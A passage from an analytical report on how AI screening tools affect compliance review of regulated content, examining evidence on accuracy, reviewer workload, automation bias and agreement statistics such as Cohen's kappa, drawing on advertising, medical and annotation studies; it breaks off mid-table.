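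Moderna was the first company to go live with Veeva's AI tools. In Veeva's account, Jason Benagh, Moderna's global marketing operations director, says he expects faster approvals and better content. Wildtype, an agency that works with both companies, reports "early signs" that the pre-check for authors improves quality. Neither gives performance figures.

Moderna planned to judge the tools first by whether reviewers trusted them, found them usable and accepted them, and to measure time and accuracy later. That order is understandable because trust is easier to measure in the first few months, but high trust could mean either that the tool is good or that people have stopped checking it. In Biro's study, 90% of the physicians trusted the AI's performance, and most of them missed most of the errors.

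Veeva's larger numbers are targets. *Modernize MLR with AI* (2026) gives a goal of getting content to market up to 80% faster, and *AI for PromoMats* gives a goal of cutting manual labour by 70% within five years. In its advice to companies, Veeva calls the present an "early stage of AI adoption in MLR".

### Software tested without reviewers

Capital One published a test of its own models and reported a weakness that buyers of such tools might not think to ask about. Checking every email against all 460 requirements would have been slow, so Purpura and colleagues used one model to select the 50 requirements most similar to each email and a second to look for breaches of those 50.

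On average, the first model selected 89% of the requirements that applied. The second model was not given the other 11%, so it could not detect breaches of them. Its 74% sensitivity applies only when it is given the right requirement. If breaches are spread evenly across the requirements, the two models together would catch about 66% of breaches (0.89 × 0.74). Purpura and colleagues report results for each stage but no combined figure.

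The test also used language models to produce its answer key. One model selected the relevant requirements, inserted breaches into clean text and confirmed that the altered text broke the rule. The results therefore measure how closely the output of small models matches that of a larger one, and a compliance officer might judge the text differently from both.

*FinGuard* (2026) presents a benchmark of exchanges between customers and financial chatbots, in which experts marked violations of financial regulation across 35 subcategories. Neither existing guard models, which filter chatbot messages for harmful content, nor much larger general-purpose models identified the violations reliably. The paper attributes the guard models' failure to their focus on broad categories such as toxicity, when most financial violations depend on specific provisions. It also proposes a way to generate training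 data from the regulations, so its authors have an interest in this result. Chatbot exchanges also differ from advertisements that somebody has drafted and revised. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a capable general-purpose model knows the rules well enough to enforce them.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* (Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan, 2026) tested software that looks up relevant passages before it answers. The software checked information on five drugs against FDA guidance on matters such as warnings and use in specific populations. This task is closer to checking a drug's label than to judging whether an advertisement exaggerates, and five drugs is a small sample.

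Tests like these can rule out a poor tool before a company buys it. They are also a reasonable guide to how a gate would perform, as long as the test items resemble the company's own material. They cannot predict the results of a second check, which depend on what reviewers do with the tool's verdicts.

### The missing comparison

The evidence lacks a comparison of the same reviewers judging the same kind of regulated content with and without automated screening. Nobody appears to have published one for medicines promotion, and none is prominent in the literature on financial promotions. Financial firms have little reason to publish such results, so one may have run a comparison without publishing it.

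AITHENA's figures show why separate results for the tool and the reviewers are not enough to tell how many errors they catch together. Suppose the tool catches 95% of errors and a reviewer alone catches 70%. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag and still finds 70% of the errors the tool missed, the pair will catch 98.5%. If the reviewer accepts every correct flag but looks for nothing else, the pair will catch 95%. If the reviewer looks for nothing else and dismisses one correct flag in four, perhaps after a long run of false alarms, the pair will catch about 71%, barely more than the reviewer alone. All three outcomes are consistent with what AITHENA has reported.

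Researchers have run similar comparisons on related tasks. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* timed pharmacists reviewing 213 prescriptions with and without an AI tool. The average review time fell from 2.33 minutes to 1.12 with the tool, and the review was faster for every prescription. The researchers think this was partly because the tool picked out likely problems and partly because it retrieved the relevant package inserts. A tool for reviewing promotional material might also save time by finding the right page of a reference, even if reviewers ignored its verdicts.

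*Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (2025) compared experienced reviewers of clinical trial data with and without an AI platform. The platform's developers ran the study. Reviewers without the platform worked in spreadsheets, so a difference in results could come from the platform's better interface as well as from the AI. A fair test of automated screening would keep the review system the same and only turn the AI's verdicts on or off.

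Agarwaal and colleagues came close to this with their shop advertisements, but they had no independent answers to judge the reviews against. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* describes one way to get such answers. It compared human-checked AI extraction with human-only extraction in six systematic reviews that were already under way. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced an entry judged the results. A medicines company could ask senior signatories to judge a sample of approved and rejected advertisements in the same way, without telling them which reviewers had seen the tool's verdict.

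## How much reviewer work does screening remove?

Screening can remove most of the reading when it is used as a gate, but as a second check it saves work only if reviewers get through each item faster. Without published timings from compliance teams, we can only estimate the likely size of either effect from an example.

### A thousand items

Suppose a team receives 1,000 items, 50 of which contain a breach, and spends 20 minutes on each. Without a tool the work takes 333 hours. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 70% catch 35 breaches and miss 15. The team then buys a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 20%. (The numbers are invented, though the two sensitivities match the averages that AITHENA quotes.)

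The tool flags 47.5 of the 50 breaches on average, and 190 of the 950 compliant items. If reviewers read only the flagged items, they read about 238 in 79 hours, which is 76% less work than reading all 1,000.

| Arrangement | Items people read | Hours | Breaches caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 1,000 | 333 | 35 |
| Gate | 238 | 79 | 33 |
| Second check, at best | 1,000 | 333 | 49 |

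The gate catches slightly fewer breaches than the reviewers did alone, even though the tool is much more sensitive than they are. The gate stops a breach only if the tool flags it and a reviewer then agrees. The tool clears 2.5 breaches, which the company publishes unread. Reviewers then miss 30% of the rest if they are no better at judging flagged items than other items.

That assumption may be too pessimistic. A flag usually points to a particular phrase, and reviewers who know that one flagged item in five contains a breach may look harder than they would if it were one in twenty. They would need a sensitivity of only 74% on flagged items (0.70 / 0.95) for the gate to catch as many breaches as before. At 90%, it would catch 43 breaches. But reviewers who have just dismissed a long run of false alarms may do worse than 70%. The tool's own test results don't cover reviewer performance, so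 a company has to measure how reviewers do on flagged items to know whether its gate reduces accuracy.

The second check catches up to 98.5% of breaches, but only if reviewers accept every correct flag and their errors are independent of the tool's. Independence means the breaches the tool misses are no harder for a person to spot than others. This is doubtful for an advertisement that leaves out an important risk, since both the tool and the reviewer may overlook something that isn't on the page.

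A second check would match the gate's 79 hours only if the average review fell from 20 minutes to less than five. Help with looking things up could provide some of that saving, as it probably did for the pharmacists who reviewed prescriptions in about half the time. But dismissing the 190 false alarms in this example, at five minutes each, would add 16 hours. Reviewers could also save time by skimming the cleared items, but the second check would then start to work as a gate without anyone having approved that use.

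### False alarms determine the hours

A gate sends people a share of items equal to *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), where *t* is the tool's sensitivity, *b* the share of items with a breach and *f* the false alarm rate. When breaches are rare, the first term is small and the share is close to *f*. In the example, raising the tool's sensitivity from 80% to 95% sends reviewers only 7.5 more items, while raising the false alarm rate by the same 15 points sends them 142 more.

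The next table keeps the tool's sensitivity at 95% and the review time at 20 minutes.

| Items with a breach | False alarm rate | Flagged per 1,000 | Precision | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 95 | 50% | 32 |
| 5% | 20% | 238 | 20% | 79 |
| 5% | 40% | 428 | 11% | 143 |
| 1% | 20% | 208 | 5% | 69 |
| 69% | 20% | 718 | 91% | 239 |

The reviewer time needed to catch each breach depends on the precision of the screening. At 20% precision, one flagged item in five is a breach, so reviewers spend 100 minutes reading five items for every breach among them. They recognise only 70% of those breaches, so each one they catch takes an average of 143 minutes. At 5% precision, it takes more than ten hours.

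High precision doesn't always save much work. The last row uses the breach rate FINRA found in filings from firms in their first year of membership. Nearly every flag in that row is correct, but the gate removes only 28% of the work because most of the material needs a person's attention.

A weaker tool can also save a lot of time while letting more breaches through, and a company that measured only hours would count it as a success. The most accurate of Capital One's small models had a sensitivity of 74% and an implied false alarm rate of about 41%. Used as a gate for the same 1,000 items, it would cut the work to about 142 hours, but reviewers would catch 26 breaches instead of 35.

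All these figures are based on a flagged item taking as long to review as any other. If flagged items are harder and take 30 minutes each, reviewers need 119 hours with the original gate, and the saving is 64%.

### Sixty million scanned advertisements

The largest published figures for automated ad screening come from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's independent advertising regulator. Its Active Ad Monitoring system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites. Models pick out those that are relevant to a topic or may break a rule, and ASA's experts get a weekly list of likely problems with explanations. ASA scanned 28 million ads in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the total for 2025 was nearly 60 million.

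This volume shows how much the software can process. It doesn't measure reviewer throughput, because people read only a selection of the ads the models pick out, and ASA doesn't report how many they read. It also doesn't measure how much work the software removed, because ASA previously relied on complaints and limited manual searches, and no one would have read most of these ads. The software usefully let the regulator look at more of the market, but that doesn't mean reviewers read less.

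ASA's work led to the amendment or removal of 33,903 ads in 2024 and 22,383 in 2025, a fall of 34% while scanning roughly doubled. These totals include ads that ASA dealt with after complaints, and they depend on which topics it chose to pursue, so the fall doesn't show that the system got worse. In 2025, ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads. By the end of that year, proactive work took up 45% of its regulatory resources, up from 5% in 2012, while complaints still took up 38%.

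Some of these sweeps look for very rare breaches. After ruling against airlines' environmental claims in 2023, the ASA monitored about 140,000 further ads and found five that clearly broke the rules. A tool with a false alarm rate of 1% would have flagged about 1,400 compliant ads alongside those five.

The ASA's trial on alcohol advertising comes closest to testing a screening gate. In early 2025 its system collected nearly 6,000 paid-for ads, and a language model checked their text and images against all the alcohol rules in the British advertising code. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the ASA gave the model examples from past rulings and principles that its experts use, and asked it to give a reason for each flag. Experts then reviewed the flagged ads. About 96% of the ads appeared to comply, 1–3% probably broke a rule and 1% needed further investigation.

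Judging the model as a gate also requires knowing how many breaches it cleared. The ASA's annual report, its briefing note on the system and its published summary of the trial describe expert review of flagged ads, but none mentions checking a sample of cleared ads. The 96% therefore depends on the share of breaches the model catches, which is unknown. It is still a fairly safe estimate of compliance, because if the model had missed half of all breaches, another 60 to 180 ads would have been at fault and more than 90% would still have complied. The same miss rate would be a serious failure for a company using the model as a gate, because half of all breaches would pass without human review.

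When the ASA's system fails to flag an ad, the ad usually stays online and unread by the regulator, as it would have without the system. A miss by a company's gate, however, releases an item that a human reviewer might otherwise have stopped.

The trial can't show how much reading the model removed either. Experts must have read the ads that ended up as likely breaches or unclear cases, at most about 240, plus any flagged ads they judged compliant. The summary omits the number of flagged ads judged compliant, which determines the false alarm rate. The reduction in reading would also vary within the same product area. About 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks raised potential issues, mostly because information on alcohol content was missing or unclear, so even a perfect screening model would have sent nearly half of them to a reviewer.

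ASA has sometimes set a filter cautiously. For ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), the system collected about 13,000 ads, and a model found human faces in 4,841 of them. It then flagged ads with people who might be under 30, although the experts were looking for people who were or seemed to be under 25. The five-year margin makes the model less likely to clear an ad with a 24-year-old in it, but it also gives experts more ads to read. The face-detection filter has no such margin, and an ad whose face the model failed to detect would have been left out of the 4,841.

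An earlier paper from Google, *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (2024), describes a method that groups similar ads, has a language model review one from each group and applies its verdict to the others. The reviews the method saved were the model's, so the result concerns computation rather than human work.

### An audit that produced 21,452 cases

German statutory health insurers publish more web pages than their medical and legal staff can keep checking. These pages are regulated content because German law governs both health advertising and what insurers must tell members about benefits. In *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, Möller (2026) screened 56,198 pages from 84 websites with a tool he had developed.

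Fixed rules and a cheap language model first sorted the pages, giving 37,983 low priority and sending 18,215, or 32%, to another language model for closer review. The workflow produced 35,998 records, each about a passage that might need attention, and sent 21,452 of them to people for case review.

Those 21,452 cases are 60% of the records. One page can produce several records, and no person had confirmed any of the cases as a breach. Dividing the cases by the number of pages gives 38%, but this doesn't show that 38% of pages had a problem or that people were spared reviewing the other 62%.

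At 20 minutes each, the cases would take about 7,150 hours, or roughly four people working full time for a year. Some would take longer, because the workflow marked 8,843 of all its records as needing a check against a legal, official or medical source. In 4,631 records the software couldn't find the quoted passage in the saved page text, so a reviewer would first have to check whether the page contained it. As with ASA, the insurers' staff weren't reading all these pages before, so the screening would create work for them. Möller presents the queue as a guide to the capacity needed. How much of that work would be worthwhile depends on the precision of the records, which nobody has measured.

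Unlike ASA's published accounts of its trial, the audit includes a check on the pages the tool had set aside. Möller drew 300 low-priority pages, deliberately including many from groups where problems seemed more likely, and had a second model review them. The model flagged a possible or material problem on 100. Because he oversampled those groups, this doesn't mean a third of all low-priority pages have problems. Some of the 100 may also be false alarms, since no person reviewed them.

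The second model found something on 1 of 30 pages from the general low-signal group, but on 32 of 75 pages about benefits or legal matters and 22 of 60 pages with medical content. If human reviewers confirmed this pattern, a gate could reasonably clear the general group, but using it to clear the other two would be reckless.

### A gate reconstructed from research abstracts

Published data on literature screening allow a direct estimate of how much reviewer work a gate would save and how many relevant records it would lose. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* compared people and language models on 1,131 research records about the social meaning of eye gaze. Screeners read each title and abstract and decided whether to keep the record for full reading. A lead reviewer screened every record, four trained student assistants split the same records,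 and the language models made seven complete passes.

Full-text reading later identified 316 eligible studies. The table shows how many of these each method kept and how many records in total reviewers would then have to read in full.

| Method | Records kept for full reading | Eligible studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42% | 83% |
| Four assistants | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 44% | 83% |
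| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 at a time | 57% | 84% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 63% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 59% | 66% |
| Lead reviewer or assistants | 57% | 98% |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4 (about 100 at a time) | 57% | 97% |

GPT-5.4 did about as well as either human method when it received the records in batches of about 100. When it received them all at once, it kept the fewest records of any method but lost a third of the eligible studies. The researchers did not vary the settings systematically enough to prove that batch size was the cause, but a compliance team still can't assume that test results from one set-up apply to another.

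Suppose GPT-5.4, run in batches, had screened the abstracts first, and the lead reviewer had read only the 493 it kept and judged them as before. This would have saved about 11 of the lead reviewer's 20 hours. But the published overlaps imply that the two together would have kept 216 eligible studies, or 68%, while the lead reviewer found 83% by reading everything. The loss is larger than in the invented example because this model missed 17% of the eligible studies instead of 5%.

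The study also supports a more favourable use of the model, which is to replace the assistants and keep the lead reviewer. The lead reviewer and the assistants together found 310 of the 316. The lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 found 307, with almost the same number of records to read in full. The assistants had spent 27 hours on screening, while the model run took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention. When GPT-5.4 replaced the lead reviewer instead, the total fell to 296, so the loss depended on whom the model replaced.

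These results probably overstate how well the combinations perform. Records went on to full reading only if at least one of four methods had kept them, and the four included both human methods and the GPT-5.4 run. Eligible studies that all four missed were therefore not counted, which makes the methods' errors look more independent than they were. The lead reviewer also made the final eligibility decisions, which may have favored that reviewer's own earlier choices.

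Two identical GPT-5.4 runs found almost the same number of eligible studies, but 29 studies appeared in only one of them. If reviewers had read only the studies the model marked eligible, whether anyone read those 29 would have depended on chance.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

The best-designed evidence on workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of letting software decide which examinations needed a second radiologist.

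The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI group, the software scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score and were supposed to finish their own reading before switching on marks that showed suspicious areas.

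| | AI-supported | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the programme found 29% more cancers with little change in false positives. The last row of the table, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, gives the number of cancers diagnosed during at least two years of follow-up after a normal result. Most studies of screening tools lack this figure, which shows what happened to the women whom the process had cleared.

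In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used those later diagnoses to calculate sensitivity for both groups. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The university's news page is headed "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is less certain because the difference between 82 and 93 later diagnoses could easily be chance. The trial's main finding was only that the AI group did not do more than 20% worse than the other group.

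MASAI saved work without losing accuracy because a radiologist still read every examination, and the software removed only a second reading of the same image for the same purpose. Many compliance processes have no such duplicate. The medical, legal and regulatory reviewers of a drug advertisement look for different problems, so dropping the legal reviewer from "low-risk" items would remove a check that nobody else performs. A bank where one supervisor approves each promotion has no second review to drop. The result applies best to a company where two reviewers make the same check, such as comparing claims with references.

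Radiologists also rejected many of the tool's strongest warnings. They were told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, and they recalled 39% of these women. Their judgement is why screening found more cancers without many more false alarms, and it required experience. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had read screening mammograms for more than five years. The radiologists also knew which group each examination belonged to, and the trial used one vendor's software in one country, so other programmes may get different results.

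### From readings to hours

MASAI counted readings but did not measure how long they took. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated that in Norway a reading takes one minute, a consensus meeting takes five minutes for each of two or three radiologists, and the tests after a recall take an hour.

At these rates, the radiologists' work in MASAI would take about 3,260 hours under double reading and 2,550 with AI. AI reduced readings by 44% but would reduce hours by only about 22%, because the software leaves the slowest steps in place. The Norwegian times are deliberately set high (the measured median for a reading was 25 seconds), and a shorter reading time would make the overall saving smaller.

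The saving is even smaller as a share of radiologists' total work. Reading screening mammograms takes 9% of their time at Norwegian breast centres, since they also examine women with symptoms and do other work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI on every examination would therefore save 4.5% of their time, or 3.3 of about 71 full-time positions. Hovda and colleagues also calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra tests would take 4.6 positions, more than the AI had saved. MASAI gives no reason to expect such a rise, but a less accurate tool, or radiologists less willing to overrule it, could cause one. The estimated saving also leaves out the time radiologists and technical staff would spend testing and maintaining the software.

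Escalation is the equivalent source of extra work in compliance. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 items, each escalation takes three specialists and a senior manager an hour each. One escalation then takes four hours of staff time, as much as 12 ordinary reviews. The gate saves 254 hours of reading, which 64 extra escalations would use up. That would happen if reviewers escalated about a third of the 190 false alarms, assuming they would have passed those items without the tool.

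## Do reviewers become more consistent, and does that make them more accurate?

Reviewers who see the same automated verdict tend to agree with each other more. The tool may be helping them find the right answer, or they may be copying its verdict even when it is wrong. Agreement rises in both cases, so a company can only tell which has happened if it knows the right answer for some items.

### Agreement and accuracy

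The decision on an advertisement can depend on who reviews it, if colleagues disagree, or on when it is reviewed, if the same reviewer stops a claim in January and approves it in June. Reviewers who agree with each other and with their own earlier decisions can still be wrong.

Disagreement between reviewers is evidence of error. When there are two options and only one is right, one of two reviewers who disagree must be wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of items, their average error rate is at least 15%. But reviewers who always agree could have any error rate, because they may both be wrong on the same items.

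Two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree on most items even if they choose the few they stop at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the share of items on which the reviewers agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them stops an item. Suppose two reviewers each stop 20 of 100 advertisements. If they both stop 12 of the same advertisements and both approve 72, *a* is 84%. By chance they would both stop 4% (0.2 × 0.2) and both approve 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so *e* is 68% and kappa is 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The same formula works for one reviewer's decisions on two dates.

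### Adverse events in cancer records

Some cancer drugs work by activating the immune system, which can then attack the skin. To find these reactions, someone has to read a patient's notes and decide whether the drug or something else caused a rash. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a tool based on GPT-4o made people better at this. Like a compliance reviewer, the reader has to judge from text, often with incomplete evidence.

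The team randomly selected 160 patients. One pair of reviewers read the notes without the tool. Another pair saw the tool's yes-or-no verdict and the excerpts that supported it, and could accept or change the verdict. All four reviewers were trained in the task, but none was a dermatologist. A dermatologist who specialises in cancer patients determined the correct answers.

| | Pair without the tool | Pair with the tool |
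|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 91% |
| False alarm rate | 13% | 8% |
| Precision | 76% | 86% |
| F1 score | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. The pair with the tool did better on every measure. They also did better than the tool alone had done on notes from 100 patients, where its sensitivity was 82% and its false alarm rate was 12%. This suggests the pair corrected some of the tool's mistakes rather than just copying it.

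But the two pairs were different people. If the second pair were more careful readers, or thought more alike, they might have done better without the tool too. Lu and colleagues report a highly significant difference in kappa, but with only two reviewers in each group, no statistical test can separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the people. The tool also found the relevant passages for the second pair, which might have helped them even if it had given no verdict.

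The evidence on time savings is even weaker, because reviewers estimated their own time in a survey after the study. The text reports a saving of about half, but a figure legend lists 15 minutes without the tool and 10 with it, a saving of a third.

The published figures can also be used to estimate how often both members of a pair were wrong about the same patient. They imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction, and that the average reviewer was wrong about 16% of patients without the tool and 8% with it. Whenever a pair disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong. Subtracting half the disagreement rate from the average error rate therefore leaves the share of patients that both got wrong, which is about 4% without the tool and 5% with it. (This assumes that the accuracy figures are averages for each pair. The agreement percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of patients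 out of 160, so the team may have left some patients out.)

Reviewers with the tool each made half as many mistakes, but both were about as likely to be wrong about the same patient as without it. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about fewer than 1% of patients. The tool may have led both to the same mistakes, or the remaining cases may have been hard for anyone. The dermatologist may also have been wrong about a few of them.

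If a hospital had used each pair for double review and sent every disagreement to an infallible expert, the final decisions would have been about equally accurate with or without the tool. The expert would have seen 7% of the patients with the tool, compared with 24% without it. The tool would have usefully reduced the expert's workload, but it would not have halved the errors that get through.

### When two reviewers share a verdict

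An invented example shows how reviewers can agree more often without becoming more accurate. Suppose half of all items contain a breach. Two reviewers and a tool each judge 80% of breaches and 80% of compliant items correctly, and their errors are independent. Without the tool, the reviewers are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.36.

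Now suppose each reviewer adopts the tool's verdict on 70% of items, chosen at random, and judges the rest alone. Each is still right 80% of the time, because the tool is as accurate as they are, but more of their errors now fall on the same items. Each reviewer is right 94% of the time when the tool is right (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), but only 24% of the time when it is wrong (0.3 × 0.8).

| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers who adopt 70% of verdicts |
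|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement | 68% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| One right, one wrong | 32% | 16% |

Suppose a company that uses double review sends every disagreement to a senior reviewer who always decides correctly. The share of final decisions that are right is 96% without the tool and 88% with it. Because the tool also makes reviewers agree far more often and halves the senior reviewer's cases, the company would probably describe it as a success in internal reports, even though three times as many wrong decisions get through.

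Agreement is also a less reliable sign that a decision is right when reviewers use the tool. The share of decisions that both reviewers agree on but get wrong rises from 6% of agreed decisions without the tool to 14% with it.

A better tool doesn't necessarily solve this. If the tool is right 90% of the time and nothing else changes, each reviewer's accuracy rises to 87%, but both reviewers get 6% of items wrong, compared with 4% without the tool. The tool has to be right about 94% of the time for double review to work as well as it did before. A company that tested reviewers one at a time would see the improvement to 87% but not the increase in items that both reviewers get wrong.

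The example is pessimistic in two ways. Real reviewers are more likely to reject a verdict that is obviously wrong than one that is right, which would make them more accurate than the tool. Two reviewers working alone also make some of the same mistakes, such as failing to notice a risk that an advertisement leaves out. If they already share many errors, a tool can't add as many new shared errors. In Lu's study, individual decisions improved and shared errors changed little, which fits this less pessimistic account.

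As with the radiologists' second reading, the example applies most directly where two reviewers make the same check.

### What happened when people corrected labels

Researchers who build language software have faced this problem for years, because they often save time by having people correct labels suggested by software instead of labeling text from scratch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn that studies reporting high quality from this method often measure quality by how much the people labeling the text agree with each other. If those people saw the same suggestions, their agreement may overstate the quality of their work. The warning comes from the literature review that introduces the team's own experiment on people correcting AI suggestions.

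They cite a small, careful experiment for the related point that errors become more systematic when people correct suggestions. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators label each word in 50 sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or adjective. The annotators first worked without help. Later they corrected suggested labels for the same sentences, half from a good program that was right on 96.4% of words and half from a poor one that was right on 81.6%. Fort and Sagot measured agreement with a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa, and accuracy against an existing set of expert labels.

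| | Agreement | Stronger annotator's accuracy | Weaker annotator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good program | 0.947 to 0.983 | 98.4% to 98.2% | 94.1% to 97.1% |
| Poor program | 0.947 to 0.944 | 98.1% to 95.8% | 94.6% to 95.2% |

(Each cell gives the result without suggestions and then with them. The first agreement figure covers all 50 sentences.)

With the good program, the weaker annotator improved and the stronger one did not, so part of the rise in agreement came from greater accuracy. With the poor program, the stronger annotator got noticeably worse but agreement barely changed, so a manager who looked only at agreement would have missed the decline. Fort and Sagot thought some of the stronger annotator's new mistakes were so obvious that they must have come from a lapse in concentration.

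The stronger annotator's errors also changed in kind, from fairly random without suggestions to more systematic with the good program. For example, the annotator repeatedly labelled past participles as adjectives, as the program did. In compliance, the equivalent would be a whole team approving the same type of unsupported claim because the tool never flags it. A company that finds one such error can at least search for the rest.

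Two annotators and 50 sentences are very little evidence, and the fall in the stronger annotator's accuracy amounts to about 12 words. The annotators had also seen the sentences before, which should have helped them the second time.

A much larger experiment found that a language model's suggestions strongly influenced people's choices in a task that often has no single right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people online to mark themes in quotes from community conversations. In the main part, these came from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each quote. Some participants worked without help, and others saw labels suggested by the model.

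People who saw the suggestions adopted many of them, and their choices moved towards the model's. Earlier research by Gao and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that suggested labels also made annotators agree more. People who saw the model's labels already highlighted took an average of 66 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though part of the difference may come from the extra question they had to answer about the suggestions. But people who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

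Schroeder and colleagues included check questions with clear answers and found no significant change in how often annotators failed them, so the annotators were still reading the quotes at least well enough to answer easy questions. The model seems to have influenced them where several labels were reasonable. Whether an advertisement gives a misleading overall impression often has more than one reasonable answer, so reviewers might catch every easy seeded error while following the tool on most of the difficult cases.

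The model also scored significantly higher when the team tested it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company would get a similarly inflated score if it tested its tool against past decisions by reviewers who had seen the tool's verdicts.

More agreement isn't always desirable when rules are vague. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that combining several people's labels by majority vote raises their measured agreement with language models but may override a defensible minority reading. In promotional review, the minority may be the one reviewer who noticed that a page of accurate sentences is misleading as a whole.

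### Why kappa falls when breaches are rare

Kappa also depends on how many items contain a breach, so it can change even when reviewers are just as accurate as before. For example, if 5% of items contained a breach instead of half, the two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time without the tool would still agree on 68% of items, but kappa would fall from 0.36 to 0.10. Each would stop 23% of items, most of them compliant, and approve the other 77%. Two people approving items at that rate would agree on 65% by chance, and kappa measures only the agreement beyond that.

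A company therefore can't fairly compare kappa between a product line with many breaches and one with few, or before and after it introduces a pre-check for authors. If authors fix the obvious breaches before submission, kappa may fall even if the reviewers are as good as they were before.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of high agreement that is almost all due to chance. The researchers trained a small language model to choose research abstracts for a literature review and compared its choices with a person's on 8,277 abstracts, of which the person had included only 34. The model and the person agreed on 86.4% of the abstracts, but kappa was only 0.045 because chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement.

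Some statisticians prefer Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two options, it sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items that the two raters select. Chance agreement is therefore low when raters select few items. On the same abstracts, AC1 was 0.84, which most people would call strong agreement.

Kappa and AC1 can each mislead on their own. The model found 31 of the 34 abstracts the person had selected, which is not apparent from a kappa of almost zero. But it also selected about 1,120 that the person had rejected, so fewer than 3% of its selections matched the person's, and a reader given only AC1 would miss this. That many false alarms might be acceptable to someone searching for every relevant study, but a compliance team would have to decide whether it could handle them.

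The gap between kappa and AC1 can be just as large when both raters are people. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reviewers checked AI-written descriptions of software and judged most of them correct. For two of the checks, kappa was 0.33 and 0.45, while AC1 was 0.92 and 0.94. The team emphasised AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything.

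That is reasonable for showing that most of the descriptions were sound, but it can hide a serious compliance problem. Suppose two reviewers each stop 3 of 100 advertisements, with no overlap. They agree on 94% of the advertisements, and AC1 is 0.94. Kappa is slightly below zero, which better describes their lack of agreement on what to stop. A company would learn more from the number of items both reviewers stopped and the number only one of them did.

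Counting copies of the same rater can inflate agreement too. Yamoah and colleagues ran their model three times and got identical answers. When they treated the person and the three runs as four raters, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.60. The model matched the person no better than before, but three of the four raters now always agreed with each other. Agreement between two reviewers who usually follow the same tool can be inflated in the same way, though to a lesser degree.

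### Does the tool agree with itself?

A tool can only make reviewers more consistent over time if its verdict on the same content doesn't change. Language models often choose words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next word, the same input often gives different answers, partly because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how a server groups requests from different users.

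Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested whether language models give the same verdict when a request is repeated. The model had to decide whether public files on blood glucose meters met US Food and Drug Administration requirements, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 requests to 14 commercial services five times a day on two days, and requested temperature 0 where the service accepted it. Twelve services changed at least one verdict.

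The next table gives results for six of them on the first day.

| Model and service | Requests with a changed verdict (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
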